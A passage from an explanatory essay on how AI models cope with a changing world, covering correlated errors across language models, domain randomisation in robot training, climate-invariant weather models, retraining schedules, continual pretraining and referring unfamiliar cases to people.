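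Using several different models spreads the risk less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the models a developer would most want to combine also tend to share the most errors.

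Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models which all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if nothing else links them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, but these figures overstate how far the models share faults, because forecasting the same outcomes also makes errors correlate. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

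Diversity among models still helps. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used the same ranking, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. With independent random rankings, the figure would be 0.3 per cent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been weak, so the gap between 20 and 0.3 per cent may not all be error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the theory behind such simulations, which is that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm separately yet leave everyone worse off because its failures coincide.

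### Training on varied simulations

Engineers who train robots in simulation often try to build a generalist. In domain randomisation, they vary the simulated world from run to run so that the real one falls within the range. *SimVLA* (2026), for example, varies one friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.0 and turns the camera by up to 5 degrees either way.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 real trials of tasks such as stacking bowls, using robot arms that had not been trained on real data. Robots that had learned from demonstrations in an unvaried simulation succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning in the same simulation raised this to 33.4 per cent, and varying the simulation during reinforcement learning raised it to 42.8 per cent.

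The choice of what to vary made a large difference. In a separate experiment without reinforcement learning, varying only the table height raised average success from 7 to 27 per cent, while varying only the lighting raised it to 13 per cent.

The method also works for software agents. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on requests with typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. It was about as accurate on clean requests as a model trained only on clean ones. Some robustness also carried over to failures that never occurred in training, such as tools that timed out. On these, the new training closed about 27 per cent of the gap between disturbed and clean conditions.

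Widening the training range doesn't help indefinitely. *AffordSim* (2026) tested a robot on picking up a banana placed anywhere within a 10 cm window. The best model succeeded in 3 trials out of 10 after training on a 10 cm window, 5 after training on 20 cm, and 4 after training on 30 cm. Ten trials are too few to distinguish 4 from 5, but the 30 cm window showed no visible benefit over the 20 cm one, despite having more than twice as many training examples.

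### When reality lies outside the range

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) describes a humanoid robot walking on soft ground with extra weight, a test that the researchers classed as outside the training conditions. Controllers trained with domain randomisation collapsed in every repetition of the training, while those trained with disturbances to the forces at the robot's joints remained stable. Such general disturbances may imitate many physical changes that nobody thought to list.

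Another option is to collect data from the new conditions. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a walking robot trained with ordinary randomisation failed every trial with a 15 kg load or on oiled plastic. The researchers recorded about 30 minutes of real movement in each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's physics, and trained the controller further in that model. The robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. This remedy can be used only after the conditions have changed, and only if the robot can fail safely while it collects the data.

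Data aimed at known failures can also help more than generally varied data. *Fail2Progress* (2025) reports 86 per cent success for a robot system retrained on examples resembling its own failures, compared with 48 per cent for one retrained with domain randomisation.

*SPiDR* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the controller produced by domain randomisation breaks a safety limit in the real world, however small the difference between the simulations and reality. Developers who must stay within a strict limit should therefore leave a margin below it.

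### Preparing weather models for a warmer climate

Landsberg and Barnes mention two remedies for weather and climate models that lag behind the climate, but report no results for either. One is to add simulated future climates to the training data. This is similar to domain randomisation, because it brings a warmer world inside the training range. It also has a similar weakness, because the AI model will learn any mistakes in the physics-based model that produced the simulations.

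The other remedy is to use climate-invariant inputs, whose meaning changes little as the world warms. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so an amount of vapour that was once extreme becomes ordinary. Relative humidity, which compares the vapour with the most the air can hold, stays in much the same range, so a rule learned from it is more likely to remain correct. In terms of the flea model, a more stable cue replaces one whose meaning shifts.

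Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026), in *WIND*, tried holding a model in a warmer state while it ran. They simulated 24 hours of a storm that struck Germany in July 2021, with the starting temperature raised by 2 K and humidity by 14 per cent. Without further correction, the model drifted back towards its training climate, and peak rainfall rose by an average of only 7.0 per cent. When they corrected the global average temperature and humidity at every step, peak rainfall rose by 13.9 per cent, close to the roughly 14 per cent that theory predicts.

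The researchers had added that 14 per cent of moisture themselves, so the agreement shows mainly that the correction prevented the drift. It is weaker evidence that the model would predict rain correctly in a warmer world. The test covered one storm, and someone still has to specify how much warming to assume.

### Adapting during use

The largest measured benefits of adaptation come from simple models that learn continuously. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 experiments with linear classifiers in which the correct answers changed partway through. On network-intrusion data, a classifier that updated its weights after every example was right 96 per cent of the time after the change, compared with 29 per cent for a frozen one. No schedule of full retraining added a worthwhile improvement to such updates.

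These were ideal conditions, because the right answer arrived immediately after each prediction, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default. A linear classifier is also much simpler than a language model.

Language-model agents can also adapt without changing their weights, by looking things up. *ChurnBench* (2026) gave an agent a stored copy of data that was 28 days old. Over 180 tasks, the agent made 45 errors from outdated information when nothing refreshed the copy, and 4 when a program refreshed each kind of record on its own schedule.

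Such a schedule depends on accurate estimates of how fast each fact changes. *ERRAND* (2026) tested refresh schedules based on published estimates. Agents completed 68.3 per cent of tasks when facts changed at about the expected rates, but only 46.7 per cent when the real rates differed from the estimates. With the study's own method, which does not rely on a fixed schedule, they completed between 66.5 and 69.7 per cent across a tenfold range of rates.

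### How often to retrain

A model with fixed weights needs retraining sooner or later, and measured drift can indicate when. Suppose each retraining costs *c*, and the weekly loss from outdated answers grows by *g* every week until the next retraining. With an interval of *h* weeks, the average weekly cost is

*c*/*h* + *gh*/2.

The first term falls as the interval lengthens and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

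*h*\* = √(2*c*/*g*).

If retraining costs $20,000 and the weekly loss grows by $400 a week, the best interval is 10 weeks, at an average cost of $4,000 a week. If drift becomes four times as fast, the best interval halves to 5 weeks. The interval doesn't need to be exact, because at the original rate of drift, retraining every 5 weeks or every 20 would cost $5,000 a week, only a quarter more than the minimum.

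*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) derives a formula of this form for how often a company should evaluate a deployed agent. The formula applies to retraining only if losses grow steadily. When the world changes in sudden jumps, the same average interval may leave a model badly outdated for weeks.

To estimate *g*, developers can keep one version of the model unchanged and test it every week on newly labelled cases. The grading must stay consistent, or a change of grader will look like drift. Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement over five months (0.53). After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimated that an evaluation became too old to rely on after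 about five weeks. That estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes.

In Dasari's experiments with frozen models, retraining on a fixed schedule usually worked better than retraining only when an alarm detected a change. On artificial data with a gradual change, accuracy after the change was 71 per cent with scheduled retraining, 61 per cent with an alarm based on the error rate and 55 per cent with a statistical drift detector. The error alarm used up most of its allotted retraining on random noise before the change, and the detector mostly missed slow changes. Alarms did slightly better only when old conditions kept returning, and that difference could be due to chance.

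Alarms also don't account for the cost of retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, note that drift detectors trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive. Their method forecasts the performance of the current model and a retrained one, then weighs the difference against the cost. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets.

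### What continual pretraining keeps and forgets

Retraining a large language model from scratch is very expensive, so developers may instead continue its pretraining on newer text. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes this as more practical when computing power is limited, and says the main risk is that the model forgets what it learned earlier.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested continual updating on 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated them month by month. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch about every two years. The best continual method mixed equal amounts of new and older text in each update, a technique called replay. The resulting models predicted web text about as well as those trained from scratch, with 2.6 times less computation.

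Without replay, the models became much worse at predicting older web pages. Replay improved predictions about mathematics and NumPy, an old and fairly stable programming library, but worsened them for PyTorch, a newer library that changes quickly. As the flea model suggests, old data help only where the old relation still holds, so no single proportion of old text suits every subject. Continual updating also left the models slightly behind on general tests, and a long series of updates can reduce a network's ability to learn.

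### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

When none of these responses is enough, a system can stop and ask a person. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that any range of conditions fixed in advance will miss some that arise in open-ended use. They want systems to detect unfamiliar inputs and choose whether to look something up, use a tool, decline to answer or hand over to a person. They report no measurements of how well this works.

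Whether a system should hand over to a person depends on what is at stake. If a wrong answer does $200 of damage and a person can reliably answer for $10, the system should hand over whenever its chance of error exceeds 5 per cent. But a model's estimate of its own chance of error may be least accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

Unfamiliar inputs are also an unreliable sign of trouble. Dasari examined a set of credit-card transactions in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted over time, but the model's accuracy didn't consistently fall. An alarm based on inputs would have interrupted work for no reason. Missing a real problem is more dangerous. If the right answers change while the inputs still look normal, developers can detect the change only by comparing the model's answers with new correct ones. They therefore need people to check a random sample of ordinary cases as well as the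 cases the system flags.

Handing over unfamiliar cases can fail when it is needed most. A team that comfortably handles 2 per cent of cases may be overwhelmed if a sudden change makes half of them unfamiliar on the same day. Because these cases arrive together, as in the bad years of the bet-hedging example, a company should plan its staffing for such a day rather than for an average one.

### Measuring the world a model works in

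All these choices depend on facts about the deployment environment. Frankenhuis and colleagues make the equivalent point about biology, where researchers have long debated whether early-life effects are useful forecasts but have seldom measured whether early conditions predict later ones.

Some researchers add that measurements of an environment must cover a timescale that fits the organism's lifespan. Likewise, a model that quotes prices needs a very different update schedule from one that corrects grammar, even if both read the same web pages. Researchers have also fitted animals and infants with cameras and recorders to find out what they experience, which can differ from what their surroundings contain. For an AI system, the closest equivalent is a log of real requests and tool outputs, which developers can use where privacy rules allow.

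Such a log can help developers estimate how fast the environment changes, by testing older versions of the model on successive months of newly labelled data. They should test each type of task separately, because an average can hide a minority that changes quickly. The log can also help them check which patterns from training still hold. For example, they can count how often real questions have no answer and how often real tools fail, then add the missing cases to the training data, as the researchers did with impossible tasks in the Beijing experiment.

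Measurement can't reveal a kind of change that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a company has recorded no sudden break in 36 months. If the chance of a break is the same every month, that record is still just compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a monthly chance of 8 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one break in the coming year would be 63 per cent. If the monthly chance is rising, the record is even less informative.

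Developers also cannot tell from a log how a model will behave when two things that always occurred together, like the coin and the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun, appear separately. They can test the model on such cases, but only for the pairs they have thought of.
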